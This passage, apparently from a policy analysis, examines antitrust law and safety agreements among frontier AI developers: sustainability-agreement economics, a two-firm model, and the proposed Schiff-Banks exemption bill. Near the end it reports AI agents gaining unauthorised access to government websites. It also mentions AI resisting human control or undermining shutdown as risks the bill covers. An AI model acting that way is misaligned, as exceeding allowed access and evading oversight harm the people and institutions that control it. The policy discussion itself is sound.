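These results pose a problem for European policy, which is open to agreements on sustainability but hostile to agreements on price. Requiring that buyers be no worse off does not solve the problem, because in Schinkel and Spiegel's model, firms that coordinate on sustainability can meet that requirement only by investing as much as they would have without an agreement.

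Schinkel and Treuren (2024) showed in *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* that the result also holds for more than two firms. They found that a legal minimum, with firms still competing, leaves buyers and firms better off in total than an output agreement that achieves the same standard. Treuren (2021) explains in *Essays in industrial economics* that the result holds if buyers will pay anything more for sustainability than it adds to the cost of production. If they will not, no firm invests, whether or not it can coordinate.

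### When one firm's effort helps its rivals

Schinkel and Spiegel's ranking can change if one firm's investment also increases demand for its rival's product, which could happen if buyers hear that an industry has improved but don't know which firm was responsible. Coordination raises investment above the competitive level if this spillover is greater than γ/2. In the numerical example, an improvement that adds $1 to what buyers will pay for a firm's own product would have to add more than 25 cents to what they will pay for the rival's.

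The economics consultancy Oxera defends some sustainability agreements on the basis of such spillovers. Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021) starts with two firms that each earn 50 from an ordinary product. If one switches to a greener product alone, it earns 25 and its rival earns 60. Neither will go first, although each would still earn 50 if both switched. The supermarket chain Lidl made such a switch in 2018, when it tried selling only Fairtrade bananas in its German and Swiss stores. Competitors did not follow, customers showed little interest, and Lidl brought back the cheaper bananas.

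Oxera then supposes that each firm would earn only 30 if both switched. Both would then prefer the ordinary product, so permission to coordinate would change nothing, though they could still blame competition law for not switching. Oxera calls this the "virtue-signalling" outcome. AI developers that ask for an exemption could be in either position, and it is impossible to tell which from the request alone.

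Whether rivals would choose more safety depends on whether a firm gains from its rival's safety efforts. Oxera gives several reasons why it might, and most of them apply to AI. Developers share a reputation, one firm's accident could bring clumsy regulation on all of them, and a large enough disaster would ruin them all.

Some executives also care about the outcome for its own sake. In Schinkel and Treuren's work, sustainability agreements still do not help when firms have such a motive, but each firm is assumed to care only about its own conduct. Oxera points out that coordination can help if firms also care about what their competitors do. A developer that fears losing control of AI has good reason to care about its rivals' conduct, because a disaster caused by a rival would be as bad as one it caused itself.

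Research is another exception. Treuren notes that joint research can raise investment when one firm's discoveries benefit the others, but says the sustainability agreements in question involve little of this, because firms are mostly adopting existing technology. Much AI safety work, however, is research, and a published method for detecting deception helps every developer. This is the best reason to doubt that the pessimistic result applies to AI, though it is much weaker for routine testing or for research that a developer keeps secret.

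### The dispute over policy

Schinkel and Treuren still oppose relaxing the law to allow the occasional good agreement. In an essay for ProMarket, they warn of "cartel greenwashing", in which firms offer as little sustainability as they can in return for permission to raise prices. They also expect governments to use private agreements as an excuse for not regulating.

One example is a Dutch plan to close five coal power plants, which provided about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. Closing them would have raised electricity prices, but other companies could have bought the plants' unused emission permits and emitted much of the carbon dioxide that the closures avoided. AI developers could create a similar problem if they cut their capabilities research and rented the spare chips to a company outside the agreement.

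Talks about a good cause can also spread to other subjects. Treuren describes an industry initiative for more sustainable washing powder that became a cover for price fixing, which led to a European cartel decision in 2011.

Supporters of sustainability agreements reply that better regulation may never come. An article published by CentroCompetencia says that regulation stops at national borders, arrives slowly, and is sometimes missing because politicians cannot agree. It adds that competition policy would have little to do with the climate if the world had a proper carbon price. AI developers could make the same argument about a global safety law. The argument justifies looking for alternatives to regulation, but it does not show that competitors would choose a high standard.

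Schinkel (2023) suggests asking whether an agreement would get an industry out of a bad situation it is stuck in, and whether the industry would still need the agreement afterwards. For AI, the second question is a reason to make any exemption temporary, because developers might keep up their safety work without a binding minimum standard if a certificate eventually let customers recognise a safer model.

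Experiments give some support to the sceptics. In *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel, 2025), pairs of participants acted as firms. Each firm chose to sell either a "fair" product or an "unfair" one, which harmed a third person if bought, and then set a price. Some pairs could first negotiate over which products to offer.

Negotiation had no significant overall effect on the share of fair products sold or on prices. But it increased fair sales among pairs who cared little about the third person, because one firm could sell the fair product at a higher price while the other sold the unfair one. Participants' concern for the third person seemed to matter more than their ability to coordinate. The experiment is only modest evidence about AI, because a laboratory market cannot reproduce a race among companies that each spend billions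 of dollars.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Gomez Martinez and colleagues cite research in which companies did more for social causes after tariff cuts exposed them to foreign competition. They also cite evidence that Norwegian family doctors controlled access to public healthcare less strictly when they faced more competition for patients.

### A two-firm example

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, and it is much simpler than the published ones. Firm *i* chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ, its rival chooses *s*ⱼ, and firm *i* earns

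(*m* − *k*)(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + *e*(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ) − *cs*ᵢ²/2.

- *m* is the sales a firm wins by being safer than its rival.
- *k* is the sales it loses because safety work makes it slower.
- *e* is its own gain from less harm across the industry, whichever firm prevents the harm.
- *c* sets the cost of safety work.

Suppose the firms choose separately. One more unit of safety brings a firm *m* − *k* + *e* and costs it *cs*ᵢ, so it stops where the two are equal:

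*s* = (*m* − *k* + *e*)/*c*, or zero if that is negative.

If they choose together, they maximise the sum of their earnings. The sales that one firm wins are sales that the other loses, so *m* and *k* drop out. One more unit of safety at either firm brings *e* to both, and the best joint level is

*s* = 2*e*/*c*.

Coordination therefore raises safety only if 2*e* > *m* − *k* + *e*, which simplifies to *e* + *k* > *m*. The table shows one case that meets this condition and one that doesn't, both with *c* = 1.

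| | *m* | *k* | *e* | Safety if firms compete | Safety if firms coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers reward safety | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Buyers reward speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When buyers reward safety, each firm earns 1.5 under competition and 2 under the agreement, so both gain by agreeing to be less safe. A firm that broke the agreement and returned to a safety level of 3 would earn 2.5, so each would have to check that the other wasn't doing more safety work than agreed.

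When buyers reward speed, the agreement raises each firm's earnings from 0 to 2, but each firm is tempted to do less safety work than it agreed to. A firm that secretly stopped its safety work would earn 4, while its honest rival would lose 2. A penalty of more than 2 would remove the temptation, as in the earlier two-firm game.

If *e* is zero, the firms jointly choose no safety, however much a careful firm would lose by acting alone. That loss explains why a firm would not go first, but the firms will agree to pay for a safer industry only if they would gain something from it.

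Now suppose that each unit of safety also prevents harm worth *x* to outsiders, who are neither developers nor customers. The firms ignore *x* whether they compete or coordinate. The best level for the firms and outsiders together is (2*e* + *x*)/*c*. If *x* = 4, that level is 6 in both cases, so the joint choice of 2 is only a third of it.

If each firm chooses a safety level of 2, the combined benefit to the firms and outsiders is 20, compared with 27 at level 3 and 36 at level 6. Coordination therefore achieves a little over half of the possible benefit when buyers reward speed, and reduces the benefit from 27 to 20 when they reward safety. A fuller calculation would also subtract what buyers lose when products improve more slowly.

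### Which case describes frontier AI

Both cases probably occur in frontier AI, because buyers notice some kinds of safety and not others. A business will quickly learn if a model leaks customer records or deletes files, and it can switch to a competitor. For this kind of safety *m* is high, so developers already have their own reasons to provide it, which an agreement could weaken.

The same customer cannot tell whether a model would help someone design a pathogen or would resist human control. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and note that waiting to see which systems fail is a poor strategy if the first failure could be catastrophic. Here *m* is close to zero while *k* is not, so competition supplies little safety and coordination could supply more.

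OpenAI's same-day promise in 2026 to match Anthropic on independent evaluators provides some indirect evidence about buyers. It suggests that OpenAI did not want to look less careful than its rival, though political pressure could also explain the promise.

There is more evidence that speed matters. The employees who signed the July statement described strong pressure not to slow down alone, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* object to getting improvements later. Neither group is representative. Four plaintiffs are too few to represent millions of subscribers, and the employees may have given rivals' behaviour more weight than customers do.

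None of this measures how many customers chose a model because it was safer, or how much more they paid. Sales figures from before and after a publicised safety failure would be better evidence, as would the price that hospitals or banks pay for a model with an independent certificate. Developers have much of this information, so an authority considering an exemption could ask for it.

In the meantime, an agreement should cover only dangers that customers cannot see or do not bear. The 20% floor in the running example does not make this distinction. A developer that already uses 12% of its research compute to make models reliable could count all of it, use another 8% on any other qualifying work, and pass the audit while doing little about catastrophic risks.

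### A floor or a fixed level

In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, firms agree on an exact level of investment, whereas a safety floor lets each developer exceed the minimum. In the two-firm example, both firms already choose a safety level of 3 when buyers reward safety, so a floor of 2 has no effect, but a fixed level of 2 would reduce safety. When buyers reward speed, either agreement raises safety from 0 to 2.

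A true floor therefore cannot lower safety in this model, and it would do little to help firms suppress competition over safety. This is an economic reason for the European safe harbor's condition that members remain free to exceed a standard.

A floor can still turn into a fixed level if customers treat every certified model as equally safe. In the earlier case where *m* is 3, if a firm wins no extra sales for safety beyond the floor, one more unit of safety at a level of 2 brings −1 + 1 = 0 and costs 2, so both firms fall back from 3 to 2. An auditor that reports only pass or fail protects commercial secrets but creates this problem. A certificate with several grades would reveal slightly more about each developer but keep some reward for exceeding the minimum.

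Developers might also agree on a very low safety floor. A low floor would be better than none when buyers reward speed, but it could do harm if legislators concluded from it that the industry had solved the problem. Oxera acknowledges that private agreements may reduce the pressure for better regulation.

In one version of the experiment by Gomez Martinez and colleagues, the firms could agree only that both would sell the fair product, which is close to agreeing on a minimum standard. With some exceptions, the results were similar to those of the main experiment. Permission to agree on a higher standard may therefore achieve little if the firms do not already want one.

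### How a floor can keep out new companies

A minimum safety standard that developers agree on privately does not bind a developer that stays out of the agreement. It can still burden that developer if large customers require certification to the standard, or if legislators copy it into law. Established companies then have a reason to choose requirements that are cheap for them and expensive for newcomers.

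The simplest way for a safety agreement to put smaller developers at a disadvantage is to impose fixed costs. Suppose compliance requires auditors, specialist staff and a secure testing facility that together cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up with sales of $100 million.

A floor set as a percentage of research compute can also favour established companies, though it looks fairer. Under a 20% floor, a company that already devotes 20% to safety has nothing to change, while a newcomer at 5% must divert 15 percentage points from the research it needs to catch up. The newcomer's safety program may also be too small to discover anything useful. If the established company has 100 units of research compute and the newcomer has 5, their safety programs would be 20 units and 1 unit.

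Some of this burden is justified, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's and should face the same tests. But the requirements should depend on what a model can do, so that a start-up with a much weaker model does not have to meet them. A newcomer should also be able to comply by contributing to shared research instead of running its own small program.

Cooperation can make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that developers can share testing tools and facilities that no single company would find worthwhile to build. Abbott considers safety standards ordinarily good for competition, except where safety is a pretext for a cartel or for excluding rivals. Shared tools would help newcomers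 only if they could use them on reasonable terms, so an authority should look closely at who has access and what they pay.

Companies can profit from a safety standard that is expensive for them, so their willingness to pay for it doesn't prove that they are sincere about safety. Suppose five established developers each pay $20 million a year to comply, or $100 million in total. If the standard keeps out a newcomer that would have taken $300 million of their annual profits, the five together gain $200 million a year even if the standard prevents no accidents.

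## Proposed safe harbors and the case against them

Several proposals would reduce the US antitrust risk for AI developers that work together on safety. Most would protect only shared research and warnings about threats. One bill in Congress goes much further and would let competitors agree to slow or stop development once they had notified the Justice Department.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a matching bill in the House. The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against distillation by Chinese developers. In their one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Schiff's office, they cite about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that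 Chinese labs used to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious to a company checking accounts one at a time.

The bill applies to a *covered AI security risk*, which means the potential of AI to do any of six things:

- be stolen, copied, developed or used by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that significantly threatens US national security
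- substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of these harms
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

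These definitions cover most of the catastrophic dangers that developers cite to justify a safety floor, but not ordinary unreliability, such as a model inventing facts or deleting a customer's files.

The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Competitors could exchange information about a covered risk or assistance with it, such as software, hardware, data and staff. The joint testing program in the running example would fit this first exemption well. Competitors could also agree to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before the restriction began, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the restriction's scope.

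The exemption is an *affirmative defence*, so a developer that is sued must show that it probably acted in good faith, and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had any purpose other than reducing the risk. This showing defeats claims for damages by subscribers and states, including claims under state antitrust laws that do not conflict with federal law. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the agreement, but would have to show that it would probably increase covered AI security risks overall, because harm to competition would not be sufficient grounds.

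### Weak conditions on a pause

The sponsors' publicity makes the bill sound narrower than it is. The press release *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes limits on deploying "high-risk AI models", but the bill also covers training and development and applies to models of any kind. The one-page summary lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal, but in the bill that list restricts only the exemption for sharing information.

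An agreement on prices would remain illegal anyway, because it neither delays nor limits AI development. A supplier boycott, which carried the greatest legal risk of the enforcement methods considered earlier, is more worrying. The bill allows companies to limit "artificial intelligence" without specifying that it must be their own. Five developers and their chip suppliers could therefore argue that denying chips to a reckless competitor limits its training and so reduces a covered risk. A court might well reject this argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only limits on a participant's own AI and by applying the ban on boycotts to the whole bill.

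The bill also has no waiting period and requires no official approval, so developers could stop training on the same day they send their notice. That would be useful after a dangerous test result. But the same procedure would protect a ten-year limit, because the bill sets no maximum length for an agreement and no expiry date for the exemption. Developers also would not have to choose the mildest restriction that worked. A six-month halt to all training could qualify even if a two-week halt for one type of model would have reduced the risk just as much.

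The bill exempts the notice from public disclosure and allows its use only in the attorney general's case for an injunction. Read literally, the limit on its use could prevent developers from using their own notice to prove their defence when subscribers sue. Congress presumably did not intend this, and a small change to the wording would fix it.

The hardest condition for developers to meet is that an agreement's only purpose be safety. A plaintiff could argue that Amodei's proposal had a second purpose, because he wanted the slowdown to preserve each company's commercial advantage. Developers could reply that safety was the only purpose, and that keeping their relative positions merely made an agreement acceptable to them. They might persuade a jury, but even one message welcoming the money saved on chips would make that much harder.

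The attorney general's power to seek an injunction also makes enforcement depend heavily on politics. An administration that opposed a slowdown could argue that the slowdown would increase a covered risk by letting China develop dangerous AI first. A sympathetic administration could ignore an agreement that went much too far.

### Progress in Congress

The bill has supporters in both parties. Its endorsers include Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Google is the only frontier developer on the sponsors' list of endorsers. In its statement, Google praises the sharing of threat intelligence and work on standards but does not mention a pause.

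By late August 2026, the House bill had not moved past its referral to the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators had also tried a faster route, the annual defence policy bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in it earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Supporters of contested measures like to attach them to the defence bill because Congress passes it every year.

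The September dispute over a coordinated slowdown made an antitrust exemption for AI companies politically harder. On September 15, two Republican senators rejected any such exemption. Josh Hawley's answer was "Absolutely not", as quoted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). By early December, apparently neither the separate bill nor the defence bill had produced an exemption. If Congress does not pass the Schiff-Banks bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

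### Proposals that would protect less

Felstead surveyed the options for Congress before the Schiff-Banks bill existed. One option was a May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute that would have exempted exchanges of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. The Schiff-Banks bill resembles this draft but requires safety to be the only purpose and adds the exemption for pauses. The Law Reform Institute endorses the bill.

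Felstead's other option for Congress is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the research venture statute described earlier, which excludes agreements that limit what members supply. The amendment would make an exception for pauses that respond to specific, narrowly defined dangers and that developers agree on through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Such pauses would then qualify for the rule of reason and, after notice, single damages.

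This approach has better safeguards than the Schiff-Banks bill, but the statute also excludes terms that restrict a member's other research, so a pause in training would need a further exception. Under the rule of reason, developers would still have to show a benefit to competition. If a court refused to count safety as one, as the Supreme Court did in *Professional Engineers*, the amendment would lower the damages without making the pause lawful.

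The antitrust agencies could act without Congress, and several groups asked them to when the agencies opened an inquiry into new collaboration guidelines in 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, wants a safe harbor for work on AI security and AI safety. It argues that the agencies' 2014 policy on cyber threats is too narrow for AI because the policy focuses on technical data such as internet addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. It also wants the agencies to consult technical bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

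That safe harbor would cover a broad range of subjects but limit what companies could agree to. It would extend to hallucinations, the false statements that models make. Customers notice these, and competition already gives developers a reason to reduce them. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute adopts Abbott's list of exclusions, which includes exchanges of sensitive information that the joint work does not need and agreements whose only effect is to limit output. The safe harbor would therefore not cover a coordinated pause.

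The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a safe harbor for competitors that collaborate on innovation, particularly in "nascent and pre-commercial technologies" such as AI, according to MLex's *DOJ, FTC should place safe harbors in US collaboration guidelines* (2026). That phrase might cover research on a model years from release, but not an agreement about ChatGPT. ITIF wants the agencies to restore their old safety zones for small collaborations, joint research and exchanges of data. It also suggests protecting research ventures in any market with more competition than a duopoly, a looser test than the old requirement of three independent competitors.

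Felstead doubts that the old thresholds would help frontier developers, which are too few and too large. He suggests an explicit safe harbor for AI safety research, or a statement that the agencies will apply the rule of reason to such research. He also suggests that the Justice Department invite developers to request a business review letter. He thinks developers may have avoided asking because the department can decline to state its intentions, which would leave them more uncertain than before.

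Amodei requested a narrow waiver for safety conversations. It would add little if it were only a promise by the agencies not to sue, because subscribers could still sue. A waiver from Congress could bar those suits too, but if it covered only conversations, it would not protect an agreement that resulted from them.

| Proposal | Conduct covered | Protection | Notice and supervision | Private and state suits | Expiry |
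|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff-Banks bill: sharing | Information and assistance on covered risks | Full defence | Internal controls on how recipients use it | Fail if the companies prove the defence | None |
| Schiff-Banks bill: limits | Delays and other limits that reduce covered risks | Full defence | Confidential notice, no approval | Fail if the companies prove the defence | None |
| Felstead's amendment | Pauses in response to specific dangers | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice | Public notice and a reviewable process | Continue, for lower damages | A time limit on each pause |
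| Safe harbor in agency guidelines | Joint safety and security work | Agencies say they will not sue | None | Unaffected | When the agencies withdraw it |
| Restored safety zones | Small collaborations, joint research, old or combined data | Agencies say they will not sue | A third party collects shared data | Unaffected | When the agencies withdraw them |
| Business review letter | The plan submitted | A statement of the Justice Department's current intention | Review before the plan begins | Unaffected | When the department changes its mind |
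| Waiver for conversations | Certain safety talks | Depends on who grants it | Possibly government mediation | Unaffected unless Congress grants it | Unspecified |

Only the Schiff-Banks bill would give a coordinated pause a complete defence against private and state suits. It might also protect an enforceable floor on safety work, though less clearly. Felstead's amendment would reduce the cost of losing a case over a pause, but it would not cover a permanent floor. The other proposals would protect conversations, shared information, testing and joint research, but not a binding floor or a limit on development.

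### Are the companies sincere?

According to Law360, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that he doubts the sincerity of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz gave "how about, don't" as his advice for AI executives who warn that they are about to destroy the world.

One argument against an exemption is that developers need it only to settle terms privately with their competitors. A developer that thinks its own model is dangerous can stop by itself, and if it wants its competitors to stop as well, it can ask Congress for a law. OpenAI, for example, acted alone when it paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

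However, OpenAI had a strong reason of its own, because its agents had gained access to government websites without permission, so its decision doesn't show that a company would accept a long slowdown while its competitors continued. Asking for a law can also fail. Lau and colleagues report that, in the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A company can, without contradiction, want regulation and also want permission to make an agreement until regulation arrives.

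The bill addresses doubts about the companies' sincerity by requiring them to prove that they acted in good faith and solely for safety. This test is demanding, but a court applies it only if someone sues, and subscribers who cannot see the notice may not know that there is an agreement to challenge.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose giving AI safety talks a proper structure until Washington has "real leadership". Existing law supports part of their case, since developers can already test each other's models and lobby together for regulation, and OpenAI said it needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google. But structuring the talks properly cannot protect an agreement to slow down if the agreement itself is unlawful. Their approach suits people who think competitors should not make such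 an agreement at all.

Passing an exemption would be one way to test whether antitrust law is the real obstacle to safety agreements. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in the sponsors' press release that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they had the exemption for two years and still agreed on nothing, they could no longer plausibly blame antitrust law.

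### Moats and cartels

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", Law360 reported, meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

The charge is weak against a simple pause, because if the leading developers stop and smaller ones do not, the smaller ones catch up. It is much stronger if the leaders can also hold back companies outside the agreement, for example by cutting off their chip supply or by writing a standard that is expensive to meet and that customers then demand. The ban on boycotts and monopolisation is meant to prevent this when companies share information, but nothing in the bill prevents it when they agree to limit AI.

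The administration supports some kinds of cooperation among developers. In an April 2026 memo quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the administration would help companies coordinate against distillation. Congress could therefore pass the half of the bill on sharing information and drop the half on limiting AI. That would help developers combat distillation but leave the law on safety floors unchanged.

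Even an agreement that excludes no competitors can be a cartel. Developers could cite a real danger and agree to a slowdown far longer than it required, saving money on research while their subscribers waited for better models. Under the bill, they would at least notify the Justice Department of the slowdown, which members of an ordinary cartel do not do. But the department could not object that the slowdown was excessive if its safety purpose was genuine and it did not increase risk. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act handles this better, because the attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

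Critics also distrust the people who would check that companies kept their promises. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei's plan for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and that evaluators who earned as much would probably depend on money from Anthropic's own backers. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Without such legal backing, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

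The bill does not address this objection, because it requires no outside audit. California's approach may partly address it. In September 2026, the state enacted frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress could protect only agreements that use officially certified evaluators, and could pay those evaluators from a fee on all frontier developers, so that no company chose or paid its own.

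The bill also does not address the fear that an exemption would replace regulation. An expiry date would help, because companies would have to return to Congress and show what they had achieved. The five-year limit on agreements under section 708 would be a reasonable model.

### What the Chamber's experts preferred

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its antitrust contributors' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The contributors were asked whether existing principles were enough or whether the risk called for an exemption or guidance. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful.

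Their reasons differed. One thought a standards organisation could handle safety under current law. Another preferred regulation before harm occurs, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to prevent it. A third wanted quick answers to requests for business review letters, and warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards under cover of safety. The earlier cases on gas burners and plastic conduit illustrate that concern.

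The sharpest answer came from a contributor who objected to the wording of the Chamber's first option, which seemed to let companies suppress competition as far as safety required. The contributor argued that this would invite agencies and courts to weigh safety against competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and which the agencies lack the expertise to do. If safety could justify harm to competition, other social goals might be used to justify it too. The contributor preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one respondent would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

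The answers help show how specialists think, but they are not a poll of the profession. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and published their answers without saying who they were or how many took part. An expert can also prefer guidance without believing that a slowdown is lawful, and some of these experts may want the agencies to explain clearly that it is unlawful.

Agency guidance works well for cooperation that is probably already lawful, such as joint testing, where the main obstacle is companies' caution. It helps much less with a coordinated pause, because the agencies cannot overrule *Professional Engineers*, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* sued without waiting for the agencies. Agencies can also easily withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024 with the 2000 guidelines that companies had relied on, so it is a poor basis for a commitment meant to last several years.

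### The running example under the Schiff-Banks bill

Suppose Congress passes the Schiff-Banks bill unchanged and the five developers want it to protect their 20% safety floor. Their notice must describe a specific risk, so they might choose loss of control over AI and AI's help with biological weapons. They should count only research on those two dangers towards the 20%. If ordinary reliability work counted too, a large part of the agreement would serve another purpose and the defence could fail. This limit would also prevent a developer from meeting most of the floor with work its customers already pay for.

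The developers would next have to show that the floor reduces risk by limiting AI, whereas in an ordinary antitrust case they would argue that it slows nobody down. The bill would clearly cover the company in the earlier sample disclosure if it complied by cutting its capabilities research by 15%. If the company instead bought more chips and cut nothing, the bill might not apply, though subscribers could then claim less harm. The bill therefore protects a pause more clearly than a milder agreement to do more safety research. Congress could correct this by adding minimum safety commitments to the conduct the bill exempts.

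The enforcement terms would fare differently:

- **Audit.** A court would probably treat the audit as part of the protected agreement. The auditor should still report only whether each firm passed, because the bill does not permit competitors to exchange cost information under the exemption for sharing, and detailed compute records reveal costs.
- **Penalty.** The bill does not mention fines. If a court accepted the fine as part of an exempt agreement, a developer that broke its promise could no longer escape payment by calling the agreement unlawful. This would remove the doubt about enforcement that weakened the fine as a deterrent.
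- **Loss of shared testing.** This is the least secure term, because the exemption for sharing information and assistance does not permit boycotts. The developers should still limit it to breaches of the testing program's own rules.

The bill might be enough to persuade a hesitant developer. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer expected to gain $50 million from the floor but refused to join because its expected legal cost was $66 million. If the new defence halved the chance of losing, the expected award would fall from $36 million to $18 million and the total cost to $48 million, just under the expected gain. Legal fees would make up most of that total, and the bill would do little to reduce them because courts often need a full trial to decide questions of purpose and good faith. If Congress also limited damages to the actual loss, the total cost would fall to $36 million.

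An American exemption would not change Article 101, so a notice to the Justice Department would not protect the developers from a fine by the European Commission.
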